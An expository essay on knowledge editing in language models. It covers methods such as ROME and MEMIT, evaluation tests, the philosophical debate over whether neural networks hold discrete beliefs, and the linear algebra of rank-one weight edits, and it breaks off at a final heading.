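# Whether Facts Are Discrete, Separately Editable Units Inside Language Models

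## What it would mean for a fact to be a separate unit

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. After training on enough text, it completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Paris", although nobody entered that fact. Knowledge editing means trying to change such an answer without fully retraining the model, usually by altering some of its weights, the numbers that training sets. The main motive, according to *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), is that a model's information goes out of date quickly and retraining from scratch is often not an option. Other motives are to remove sensitive information and to correct single mistakes.

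Most editing methods assume that a model stores facts somewhat like entries in a database, and that an editor can replace any one of them without changing the rest. Whether a trained network works that way is an open question, and the answer depends on which of several assumptions we mean. Telling these assumptions apart takes some knowledge of what happens inside the model.

### From text to a next word

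Current language models are mostly transformers, a network design that processes text in a stack of layers. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. From then on every token has a running vector, its hidden state, and each layer adds something to it. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$ is

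$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ comes from the layer's attention part and $m$ from its MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron).

Attention moves information between positions. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, each attention head computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, then adds up transformed copies of their hidden states in proportion to the weights. So the state at "Tower" can include information from "Eiffel", and the state at the final "of" can include whatever earlier layers have built up at "Tower". The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Many researchers describe the MLP as a memory that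 takes the input vector as a key and returns the output vector as the value. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the last token's hidden state into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

A language model applies the same matrices to every token of every text. Its design reserves no place for facts about the Eiffel Tower, so if a trained model has such a place, training produced it. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so an answer can build up over many layers. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a simple decoder for each layer of eight models to read the most likely next token from that layer's hidden state. The decoder's top candidate matched the model's final choice at about 20% of positions in the earliest layers, and at about 35%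 roughly a fifth of the way through the layers. These figures are for prediction on ordinary text in general, so they don't show how a model arrives at a fact.

### The triple and the editing task

Researchers who study model editing write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, $(s, r, o)$. I will use (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris) as the example throughout. To check whether a model has a fact, Zhong and colleagues write a template for each relation, fill in the subject, and compare the model's continuation with the object. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same criterion and calls a triple "stored" when the model predicts the object from a suitable prompt. This criterion describes only the model's output, so a model could meet it with its weights organized in almost any way.

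The subject-relation-object format simplifies facts even before any editing, though it suits facts with one correct object, such as the Eiffel Tower's city. *SetKE* (2025) gives the example of the Roman Empire, which lay in both Europe and Asia, so the relation "continent" has two correct objects. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) found a prompt in a standard dataset that listed "actor" as the only right answer for Tom Hanks's profession, while a web search listed 13 professions.

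An edit replaces $(s, r, o)$ with $(s, r, o^*)$, here (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome). Yan and colleagues state the goal over the set $P$ of all prompts that ask for the object of this subject and relation. If $M'$ is the edited model, then

$$M'(p) = o^* \quad \text{for every } p \in P.$$

*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) also requires the new weights to encode the new triple "without changing any other aspect of the model's knowledge". Nobody can fully verify this condition or the one on $P$, because both cover endlessly many cases. Editing methods do not receive $P$. In practice, as Hase and colleagues point out, a method takes one prompt and changes the model's output for it from the old answer to the new one.

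So researchers sample, with three usual tests. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) works through them on the Eiffel Tower, and with Rome as the new city they come out like this:

- Efficacy (also reliability): the edited prompt itself should now yield Rome.
- Generalization: a paraphrase such as "The Tower of Eiffel stands in" should yield Rome too.
- Locality (also specificity): a prompt about something else, such as the Louvre, should still yield Paris.

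Meng and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose, CounterFact, with 21,919 false facts to insert. Each comes with two paraphrases and ten "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects that share the old object. An edit passes on efficacy if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, already did this in 22.2% of cases before editing. Their method, ROME, writes one association into one MLP layer through a rank-one change to a weight matrix, and it raised the figure to 100.0%. The score on paraphrases rose from 24.7% to 96.4%. The old object stayed ahead on 78.1% of neighbourhood prompts before editing, and this fell to 75.4% afterwards.

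These scores are good, but locality scores depend heavily on which unrelated prompts the tester picks. The same paper also used an older benchmark, zsRE, which checks one randomly chosen fact per edit. On zsRE, plain fine-tuning of a single layer looked harmless, with accuracy on the unrelated facts at 23.2%, against 24.2% for the unedited model. On CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, fine-tuning cut the score from 78.1% to 40.4%. But even those prompts ask only about other subjects, so they don't test whether an edit changes other facts about the same subject. For example, *ALOE* (2026) notes that an edit to someone's birthplace should apply to rewordings of the same question and leave the answer about the person's employer unchanged.

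### One row or many answers

If a database stores each fact as a row of subject, relation and object, someone can move the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome by changing one row. This section compares that edit with what a language model would have to do. Some of the questions below come from *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), which illustrates its test with the same edit and pairs the tower with the Champ de Mars, the park where it stands.

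| Question | Database after one changed row | Model after an ideal edit |
|---|---|---|
| Which city is the Eiffel Tower in? | Rome | Rome |
| Where does the Tower of Eiffel stand? | Rome (same row) | Rome |
| Which landmarks are in Rome? | List gains the tower (same row, searched by object) | List gains the tower |
| Which country is the tower in? | France (another row) | Italy |
| What stands near the Champ de Mars? | The tower (another row) | Unclear |
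| When did builders complete the tower? | 1889 | 1889 |
| Which city is the Louvre in? | Paris | Paris |

The database now places the tower in Rome, France. Keeping the rows consistent is the job of the people who maintain the database. Hase and colleagues note that if language models were like databases, contradictions in their output would likewise be the developers' responsibility. Most researchers who work on model editing want the model to make the related change itself, so that when the tower's city is changed to Rome, the model also places it in Italy.

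If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, it is less clear what should happen to the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower stands. Either the park stays in Paris without the tower or it moves to Rome too. Rosati and colleagues count an edit as successful if the generated passages fit the new fact, do not contradict one another, and change as few other properties as possible, which would favour keeping the park in Paris.

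Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, made the Paris-to-Rome edit on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and looked at what changed inside. They used MEMIT, a successor of ROME that spreads the change over several layers, and a tool that breaks the activity of the MLP layers into about 426,000 features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable kind of text. The edit made Rome the model's top completion. The features that appeared included ones for Rome and Italy, but also for Caesar and his legions, Romulus and Remus, and rival popes. Features for the Louvre, the French Revolution and French cities such as Le Havre and Nice became inactive.

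This result leaves open whether the edited weights contain anything about popes, because any model about to output "Rome" might well activate Roman features, whatever made it choose Rome. The tool was also built from the unedited model and fitted the edited one poorly on this prompt (0.49 on the stricter of its two scores of fit). A few prominent features appeared in edits on unrelated subjects, which suggests that they are traces of the editing method. Still, the change on this one prompt involved much more than two city names.

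### Four claims behind the task

The instruction to replace one triple and leave the rest alone makes sense only if four conditions hold for facts in models, and each condition has a simple test.

1. *Separate storage*: some part of the weights holds one fact and no others. To test it, find the weights that carry the tower's city, disable them, and see whether the model loses that answer and keeps all its others.
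2. *Separate change*: an editor can alter one fact while everything else that the model can reproduce stays as it was. To test it, edit the tower's city and compare the model's answers to other prompts before and after, starting with the most closely related ones.
3. *One store for all uses*: every way of asking for a fact draws on the same stored thing. To test it, edit with one wording, then try paraphrases, the question from the other end ("Which landmarks are in Rome?"), and questions that need the city as an intermediate step.
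4. *Independent content*: a fact can change without other facts having to change with it. The test needs no model. Suppose that the tower is in Rome, and look for a true sentence that has become false.

The fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris does not have independent content, because changing the city to Rome would also make "The Eiffel Tower is in France" false. The tower's colour is more independent, since changing it would affect very few other facts. So the claim that facts have independent content can be true of some triples and false of others within the same model.

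The three usual tests cover only part of this. Paraphrase prompts test whether all uses of a fact draw on one store, but only for rewordings of the same question. Neighbourhood prompts test whether a fact can change separately, but only against the neighbours that someone thought to include. No behavioural test examines the weights, so a model could score perfectly on all three however its facts are stored. None of the three tests whether a fact's content is independent of other facts. Newer work has begun to fill that last gap. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists the three as the field's traditional measures and names MQuAKE and RippleEdits as benchmarks that added a check on an edit's consequences. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines generality to cover both paraphrases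 and any query whose answer logically depends on the edited fact.

### How the claims come apart

A fact can be easy to change on its own even if it isn't stored separately. For example, a machine could remember two numbers, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, by storing only their sum, 8, and the difference $a - b$, which is −2. Both stored numbers depend on both $a$ and $b$, and erasing either one makes $a$ and $b$ unrecoverable. Yet adding 7 to both stored numbers changes $a$ to 10 and leaves $b$ alone. The sum becomes 15, the difference becomes 5, and $b$ is still $(15 - 5)/2 = 5$. Meng and colleagues similarly treat an MLP weight matrix as one store that holds many associations at once and can be given a new one by a single calculated update. Finding that a fact is spread across the network therefore does not show that editing it must fail.

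A fact can also have its own location in the model without being separately editable. Suppose the tower's city is stored in its own small group of weights, and the model derives the tower's country by first retrieving the city and then retrieving that city's country. Writing Rome into those weights changes the country to Italy as well. That side effect is welcome, but others may not be. Yan and colleagues observe that a database requires every key to be unique, whereas retrieval in an MLP layer is fuzzy and returns a blend of stored values. An edit to the tower's city could therefore also change answers about subjects whose vectors resemble the tower's.

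Separate storage and separate change can both hold even when a fact has no single store for all its uses. Meng and colleagues report that, for their method, "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" are separate associations, so changing both takes two edits. Each sentence might have its own location and its own clean edit, even though a reader would call them one fact.

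Wording matters too, though the evidence is harder to interpret. Yan and colleagues describe an edit that moves Slovenia from Europe to Antarctica but often fails when the prompt uses "Republic of Slovenia". This could mean that the model stores the fact more than once, or equally that it stores the fact once and the edit was too narrow. *ALOE* treats narrow edits as a problem of choosing which hidden states should receive the edit, as well as what to write. Benz and colleagues applied causal tracing, which scrambles the subject and looks for the hidden state that brings the answer back when restored, to three prompts about the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL. It pointed to layer 16 for one wording, layer 12 for another and layer 20 for the third. This is a hint at most, because the test used only three hand-picked prompts on an old model, and the variation may come from the tracing method.

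Separate change and independent content conflict most directly. If an editor could change the tower's city and nothing else, the model would put the tower in both Rome and France. If the edit also changes the country to Italy, it has altered another triple, and a strict locality test would count that as damage. The 2026 definition that counts logical consequences tries to avoid this conflict by requiring unchanged answers only for queries that depend on unrelated knowledge, but someone must still decide what is related. Hase and colleagues argue that often no single answer exists. For example, if the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, several other homes would be about equally plausible. Similarly, the request (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris → Rome) is the same whether the tower always stood in Rome or was moved there last year. In the first case, much of what people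 have written about Paris since 1889 is wrong, while in the second nearly all of it stands.

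## The philosophical argument over discrete beliefs in neural networks

In 1990, philosophers argued over a version of this question for networks with a few dozen weights. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, asked whether a neural network could hold beliefs as separate items. Connectionism was a research programme that tried to explain the mind using networks of simple units whose connection weights come from training. Eliminativism about something is the claim that it does not exist. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that if networks of a certain sort turn out to be the right account of human memory, then beliefs, as people ordinarily think of them, do not exist. They took no position on whether such networks are the right account.

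### What it takes for a belief to be discrete

Their argument starts from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people's behaviour by what they believe and want. They think this practice assumes propositional modularity, the idea that beliefs are functionally discrete, have meaning, and cause other beliefs and behaviour.

"Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" argues that people think of beliefs as discrete, since everyone understands a story in which Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. The paper grants that Henry could never have had this belief without knowing about cars and keys, and that learning one thing often leads people to conclude others. But it holds that a person with the necessary background knowledge can gain or lose one belief without changing the others.

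In folk psychology, beliefs can also affect reasoning separately. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief is enough to conclude that the butler is lying. Folk psychology assumes that there is usually a fact about whether he used the belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both. So it must be possible for him to hold both beliefs but use only one to reach his conclusion. The usual tests of efficacy, generalization and locality for model edits don't check for this.

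Older models of memory fit propositional modularity easily. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to concepts such as "cat" and "paws". A modeller can delete one proposition by removing its node and links, leaving the rest unchanged. Knowledge editing methods are usually based on much the same idea, that one fact in a language model can be changed without altering the others.

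### Networks A and B

For contrast, Ramsey and colleagues built Network A, with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. They encoded each proposition as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten true propositions, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have fins". They used backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce error, until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. If each unit feeds every unit in the next layer, as is usual, the network has 68 connection weights and 5 biases (constants that shift a unit's activity).

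In the network described in "Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990), every answer depends on many weights and biases, and each weight or bias affects many answers. The paper concludes that no part of the network stands for "Dogs have fur", and that it makes no sense to ask whether the network used that proposition in a given computation.

They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the addition would be easy to locate. Networks A and B instead differed in many scattered places, and none of the differences corresponded to the fact about eggs. Networks trained on a few more or fewer propositions would differ again, and although all of them would encode the information that dogs have fur, they would share no feature that a modeller could describe in terms of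 weights and units. Folk psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group, but to the modeller the corresponding networks are only "a chaotically disjunctive set".

The comparison of Networks A and B is weaker than it looks because two training runs on the same sixteen propositions will also generally end with different weights if they start from different random ones. The scattered differences may therefore have little to do with adding "Fish have eggs". A closer parallel to Henry would start from the trained Network A and look for a weight change that adds this proposition and leaves the other sixteen answers unchanged. The paper does not include this test, though researchers who edit language models now attempt it on a much larger scale. The machine that stores only a sum and a difference shows that spread-out storage does not rule out changing one item without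 altering the others.

The thesis covers only networks that meet three conditions: training has spread the information widely over the weights, the hidden units have no natural symbolic meaning, and the modeller presents the network as an account of thinking, not of the physical system that carries it out. The last condition hardly matters for language models, because the network is itself the thing under study. It is less clear whether their hidden units lack meaning. Friedman and Song's tool broke a model's activity into features that mostly respond to recognizable subjects, but each feature is usually a pattern over many units.

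### The objections they answered

Some critics, Daniel Dennett among them, thought toy networks would never scale up to thousands of propositions. Others thought such networks could not generalize. Ramsey and colleagues replied that Network A gave the right answers to "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set. They added that their thesis is conditional, so it would survive even if such networks failed as models of memory. Language models have since removed the doubt about scale. One complaint that still has some force is that a person can remember where the keys are after being told, while a network seems to need retraining. Rank-one editing is an attempt to give networks something like this ability.

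A more serious objection was that a network might store propositions discretely in a way that nobody has noticed. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, so that nobody could find the sentence just by looking at the memory. Someone who understood the system could still erase that sentence and leave the others untouched. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out such a hidden code and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to critics to show that one was likely. That was reasonable in 1990, and much of the later work on locating facts in language models can be read as an attempt to show this.

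Another proposal was that a network's beliefs are patterns of activity in its hidden units rather than features of its weights. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12). These values define a point in a four-dimensional space, and each proposition has its own point. Ramsey, Stich and Garon replied that beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even on days when you didn't think about it, but a network has only one activation pattern at a time, and only while it processes an input. The same is true of a language model's hidden states, which the model computes afresh for each text.

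Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested something like a repair, in which the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, just as a sugar cube is soluble even when it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that dispositions last, but denied that they are discrete. If the same weights produce the reactions to both the hotel and the train, no fact determines that Clouseau used one belief and not the other.

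### Replies from other philosophers

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, reconstructed the argument roughly as follows:

1. The network has no discrete part that stands for a single proposition.
2. So the representation of a single proposition cannot plausibly cause anything that the network does.
3. Folk psychology holds that single beliefs cause particular inferences and actions.
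4. So if such networks are the best models of human thinking, folk psychology is false.

She accepts that many networks have no such parts, but denies that anything about causation follows from this. A representation that many weights carry jointly can still have effects, and Ramsey and colleagues never argued that it can't. Something that is discrete in one theory also need not be discrete in a lower-level theory. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as one thing with a distinct effect, although the complex of molecules that makes it up may play no single role in biochemistry.

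Forster and Saidel made the same point in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), using a simple working network as a counterexample. According to Egan, one can add or delete a single representation in that network even though it is spread over many units. A critic can reply that whatever acts separately in the network isn't truly distributed, so whether the example succeeds depends on what "distributed" means.

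Egan also doubts the story about Henry. In her version, when he forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also loses the beliefs that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. These are distinct beliefs by ordinary standards, so it is doubtful that people lose beliefs strictly one at a time. This is the problem of independent content again. If Egan is right, an editor who wants exactly one triple to change, with no consequences, is holding a language model to a stricter standard than everyday psychology applies to people.

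Egan argues more broadly that folk psychology makes no claims about how beliefs are built. Children can explain people's behavior by their beliefs at about six, and no evidence suggests that they have opinions about mental architecture. Bogdan (2015) similarly describes commonsense psychology as a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, not as an early theory of the mind. If these replies are right, we can keep using the word "belief" even if beliefs are not stored as separate units. Editing a particular belief may still be difficult. Egan says that changing the weights can change what a distributed network represents, but that it may not be clear how to do this for a chosen proposition.

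Andy Clark proposed instead that a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without the belief about the crash, but would have dialled without the belief that cats have fur. This test does not require beliefs to be discrete items in the head. Stich replied in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), again using Clouseau. Suppose the belief about the train led Clouseau to his conclusion, but without it he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train did not cause the conclusion.

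An editor can run Clark's test on a language model instead of imagining it, but the same difficulty appears. Suppose a model places the Eiffel Tower in France, and someone edits the city to Rome. If the model now answers Italy, the country depended on the city. If it still answers France, the answer alone does not show whether the model never used the city or whether another route to "France" took over.

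By then, Stich had also lost faith in the original conclusion. He thought that when a theory is badly mistaken, ordinary ideas about reference often don't settle whether its terms refer to anything, so the claim that beliefs do not exist may be neither true nor false. If he is right, there may also be no answer to whether a language model really believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, though the effects of an edit can still be measured.

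### Tacit knowledge and the evidence from edits

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, brought this debate to language models. She borrows an idea of the philosopher Martin Davies, tacit knowledge, which lies between two extremes. A system with explicit knowledge looks up a stored statement, as a database does. A system that merely conforms to a rule behaves as the rule describes, whatever happens inside it. A classifier of cats and dogs might conform equally well to a rule about ears and to one about pupils. Tacit knowledge requires an internal structure that actually produces the behaviour, even if nobody can read it off the system. Davies set three conditions:

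- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
- *Causal systematicity*: inputs that share a pattern of meaning reach their outputs through a common causal factor. One mechanism would handle every prompt about the Eiffel Tower's city, and another would handle every prompt about the Brandenburg Gate's. A network that had memorized each sentence separately would fail.
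- *Syntactic structure*: inputs of the same kind share some internal property that brings the common factor into play.

Davies thought that distributed networks lack syntactic structure. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs share no identical property that could trigger the same mechanism. Budding relaxes this condition and requires only that inputs with similar meanings have nearby vectors. Her evidence that language models are causally systematic comes from ROME, the rank-one editing method of Meng and colleagues. If an edit changes a common factor, the model's answers should change on every prompt that depends on that factor and on no others. ROME largely matches this prediction, scoring high on changing answers to paraphrases and fairly high on leaving answers to unrelated prompts unchanged. Budding calls the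 evidence compelling but preliminary.

Do successful edits show that the three conditions hold? Semantic description needs no edits, since prompts and completions are made of words.

The evidence for causal systematicity is suggestive at best. ROME makes its edit at the last token of the subject, and every paraphrase that names the tower sends a vector for "Tower" through the edited layer. A strong signal for Rome placed there could change the answers to all of those prompts, even if the unedited model had learned a separate association for each wording. Davies, in a passage that Egan quotes, says that causal systematicity requires "real commonality of process", which is more than passing through the same layer. Erasing something and finding that every wording loses Paris while other facts survive would be better evidence. Budding herself notes a replication in which edits at other locations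 worked about as well as edits at those picked out by causal tracing, so a successful edit doesn't reveal where the common factor is, if there is one. She adds that the factor might extend over several layers.

Whether a model is causally systematic also depends on which pattern is considered. As the Space Needle example showed, ROME needs a separate edit for the reversed sentence. A model could therefore be systematic across prompts that start from the subject but not across all ways of asking about a fact. Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense comes close to the claim that one store serves all uses, and that claim concerns the wider pattern.

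The relaxed version of syntactic structure has its own problem. Budding credits the embedding layer with grouping similar inputs, but that layer gives a token the same vector in every sentence, apart from any marking of its position, and attention adds context only afterwards. The failed edits on "Republic of Slovenia", which ends in the same word as "Slovenia", suggest that an edit's success depends on how close the vectors are by the time they reach the edited layer. An edit can also carry over to a different subject whose vector is close, and the relaxed condition doesn't distinguish the same fact from a similar one.

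### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for beliefs as items inside a system. They hold that beliefs are patterns in behaviour, not internal causes. Egan calls this view neo-Rylean, after Gilbert Ryle, and attributes it to Dennett and Tim van Gelder. On this view, to believe that the tower is in Paris is to be disposed to say so, to look for it there, and so on. If a system behaves in the right way, no discovery about its weights could then show that it lacks beliefs. *A Philosophy of Model Editing*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, applies a similar idea to language models. It claims that a fact is "enacted" by the network rather than stored, but offers no experiments to support this.

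Researchers who edit models already use a thin version of this view when they say a model stores a triple because it completes the right prompt. If belief is only a pattern of responses, it doesn't matter whether the model stores facts separately, and whether they can be changed separately is a question about its outputs. If an edited model said the Eiffel Tower was in the city of Rome but the country of France, only part of the pattern would have changed. Whether the model now believed the tower was in Rome would be a matter of degree, and nothing else in the weights would settle it.

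Egan objects that treating beliefs as nothing more than dispositions does not match how people explain behaviour. "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" seems to name a cause, just as "The fire started because the electrical system was overloaded" does. Egan imagines a robot that acts exactly like a person because Martian scientists control it remotely. The robot has the same dispositions as a person, but its behaviour does not come from beliefs of its own. On her account, then, inner causes matter to whether something has beliefs, though they need not be discrete.

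### Criteria for a belief representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal representation of truth or falsity that a language model uses in producing its output. They propose four criteria for such a representation, each a matter of degree. They grant that many accounts of belief require no inner representation, but they look for one because the usual ways of eliciting beliefs fail with language models. Economists can learn which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by offering a dollar if the claim the person picks is true, but a model cannot collect the dollar. Researchers can, however, see and alter everything inside a model.

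*Accuracy* means that the mark is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. Accuracy is not enough, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any usable test set. The two authors had earlier tested probes, which are small separate models trained to detect truth from a language model's internal state. The probes scored over 80% on common facts. When the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negations.

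*Coherence* means that the mark is logically consistent and stays the same when a statement is reworded. For example, a model that accepts "Paris is in France" should reject its negation. *Uniformity* means that the mark can be read the same way across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction of truth seems to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. *Use* means that the model relies on the mark, which researchers can test by flipping it. If a model normally recommends an umbrella for the rain, but recommends a newspaper after researchers mark "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, that is evidence of use.

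These criteria concern a general signal for truth. A model could have such a signal however it stores the Eiffel Tower's city, so meeting the criteria shows little about whether facts are stored separately. The criteria are relevant to editing, though. If a model accepts "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" after an edit but still rejects "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris", it has become less coherent, and its new answer looks less like a belief. An edit that changed only the target statement would usually have this effect.

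Herrmann and Levinstein apply the criteria to a model at one moment and leave open how its beliefs should change when its weights change. For people, they cite the standard Bayesian rule that someone who learns $E$ should set their new probability for any claim to their old probability for that claim given $E$.

$$P_1(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid E)$$

Someone who followed this rule and learned that the tower stands in Rome would also become confident that it stands in Italy.

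## Why a weight edit to one fact reaches others

A weight edit to one fact reaches others because the model multiplies every token of every text by the edited matrix. A person who learned that the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome would instead change other beliefs by inference. For rank-one edits, a short formula gives the size of the effect on any other input. The formula bears mainly on whether facts can be changed separately, and it is based on the idea that an MLP layer works as a memory.

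### An MLP layer as a memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed this reading. They treat each row of the layer's first matrix as a key $k_i$ and the matching row of its second matrix as a value $v_i$. Leaving out a constant term, the layer's output for an input vector $x$ is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

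The layer compares $x$ with every key, uses the function $f$ to set negative matches to zero, and adds up the values, each weighted by its key's match.

Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to in a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer. They sampled 160 keys and collected the 25 pieces of training text that triggered each one most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers they were more often about meaning, such as text about TV shows. The published examples are all categories of text, not facts about one subject.

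The layer also combines many memories. A typical input triggered between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 keys. In at least about 68% of cases, the word ranked highest by the layer's output was not the word ranked highest by any single value in it. A fact such as the tower's city is therefore unlikely to be stored in one key and one value, even if it has its own place in the layer.

A fact might lie along a direction that involves many neurons instead of in a single neuron. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes a model that first forms a "Michael Jordan" feature and then uses a matrix to turn it into "plays basketball". Models represent more features than they have neurons, so features have to share neurons, which researchers call superposition. Beckmann argues that the matrix can still be understood as a memory, because it maps a direction to a definite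 output even when that direction matches no single neuron.

Beckmann also points out that any matrix multiplication can be read either as recalling stored outputs or as combining inputs to detect a pattern, and that the two readings are mathematically equivalent. So being able to describe an MLP layer as a memory does not show that training stored facts in it. He suggests checking whether a single input feature accounts for most of the weight behind an output feature, which would point to recall, but leaves the test to future work.

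### The ROME edit, step by step

For ROME, Meng and colleagues interpret the layer as a memory in a different way, treating its whole second matrix $W$ as one store. A key $k$ is the full vector that reaches $W$, which in Geva's terms is the list of all 4,096 match scores, and the value is $Wk$. To change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the method takes three steps.

1. *Choose the key.* Run text ending in "Eiffel Tower" through the model and record the vector that reaches $W$ at the subject's last token, "Tower". In GPT-2 XL the edited layer is number 18, in the middle of the range that causal tracing had picked out. Earlier words affect this vector, so ROME averages it over several short random beginnings.
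2. *Find the value.* Search for a vector $v$ that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the layer's output at "Tower". A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were. This step changes no weights.
3. *Change the matrix* so that $k$ now produces $v$:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

Here $C$ is the covariance of the keys, a table of how strongly each pair of coordinates tends to be large together. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, which included all kinds of words, not just subject names.

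Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ shows that the edit works. The two copies of $k^\top C^{-1}k$ cancel, leaving $Wk + (v - Wk) = v$. Many other matrices would also send $k$ to $v$, and the reason for this one is a least-squares argument. Put the old keys in the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values in $V$, and assume that $W$ already makes the total squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$ as small as possible. Among all matrices that satisfy $W'k = v$, the edit should pick the one that raises this error least. Setting the derivative to zero under that constraint gives

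$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k^\top$$

for some vector $\Lambda$, so the change must be $\Lambda (C^{-1}k)^\top$. The requirement $W'k = v$ then fixes $\Lambda$.

The change to $W$ has rank one because it is one column vector times one row vector. It usually alters almost every entry, so even a perfect edit does not store the tower's new city in its own separate weights.

### What the edit does to any other key

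Multiplying the change by some other key $k'$ gives the shift in that key's output:

$$W'k' - Wk' = (v - Wk)\cdot\frac{k^\top C^{-1}k'}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

The edit moves every key's output along the same line, the one that turned the tower's output into Rome's. The fraction on the right, the interference factor, sets how far each output moves. It is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key whose output doesn't change. When it is negative, the output moves in the opposite direction.

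A two-coordinate example shows what $C$ does. Let the edited key be $k = (1, 0)$. In the middle column below, $C$ is the identity matrix, so the two coordinates vary independently. In the right-hand column, $C$ has ones on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, so they tend to rise together.

| Other key $k'$ | Factor, independent coordinates | Factor, correlated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 0.6 | 0.2 |
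| $(0.6, -0.8)$ | 0.6 | 1.0 |

With correlated coordinates, $C^{-1}k$ is proportional to $(1, -0.5)$. The numerator is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ for the first key, $(0.6, 0.8)$, and $0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0$ for the second, $(0.6, -0.8)$. The edit writes along a direction in which ordinary keys usually have only a small component, so it changes common keys like the first only slightly, while the unusual second key receives the full shift. The least-squares argument limits total damage over a sample of ordinary text, so a rare name can be affected much more than the average suggests.

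A nonzero factor may leave an answer unchanged. The edit shifts the output of one layer, and the model still gives its old answer if that answer's probability was far enough above the alternatives. This is consistent with ROME's small drop in accuracy on neighbourhood prompts.

The same factor, the overlap between two keys, determines whether an edit carries over to a paraphrase such as "Republic of Slovenia". Yan and colleagues measured a normalized version of this overlap in Llama 2 on 100 facts from CounterFact. Rephrasing the subject generally cut the overlap from 1.0 to below 0.4, in some cases to the level of random keys. Yet the keys for Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant overlapped. An editor can make up for weak overlap with a paraphrase by choosing a more extreme $v$, but this enlarges $v - Wk$ and therefore the shift at every other key.

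### One key for every fact about a subject

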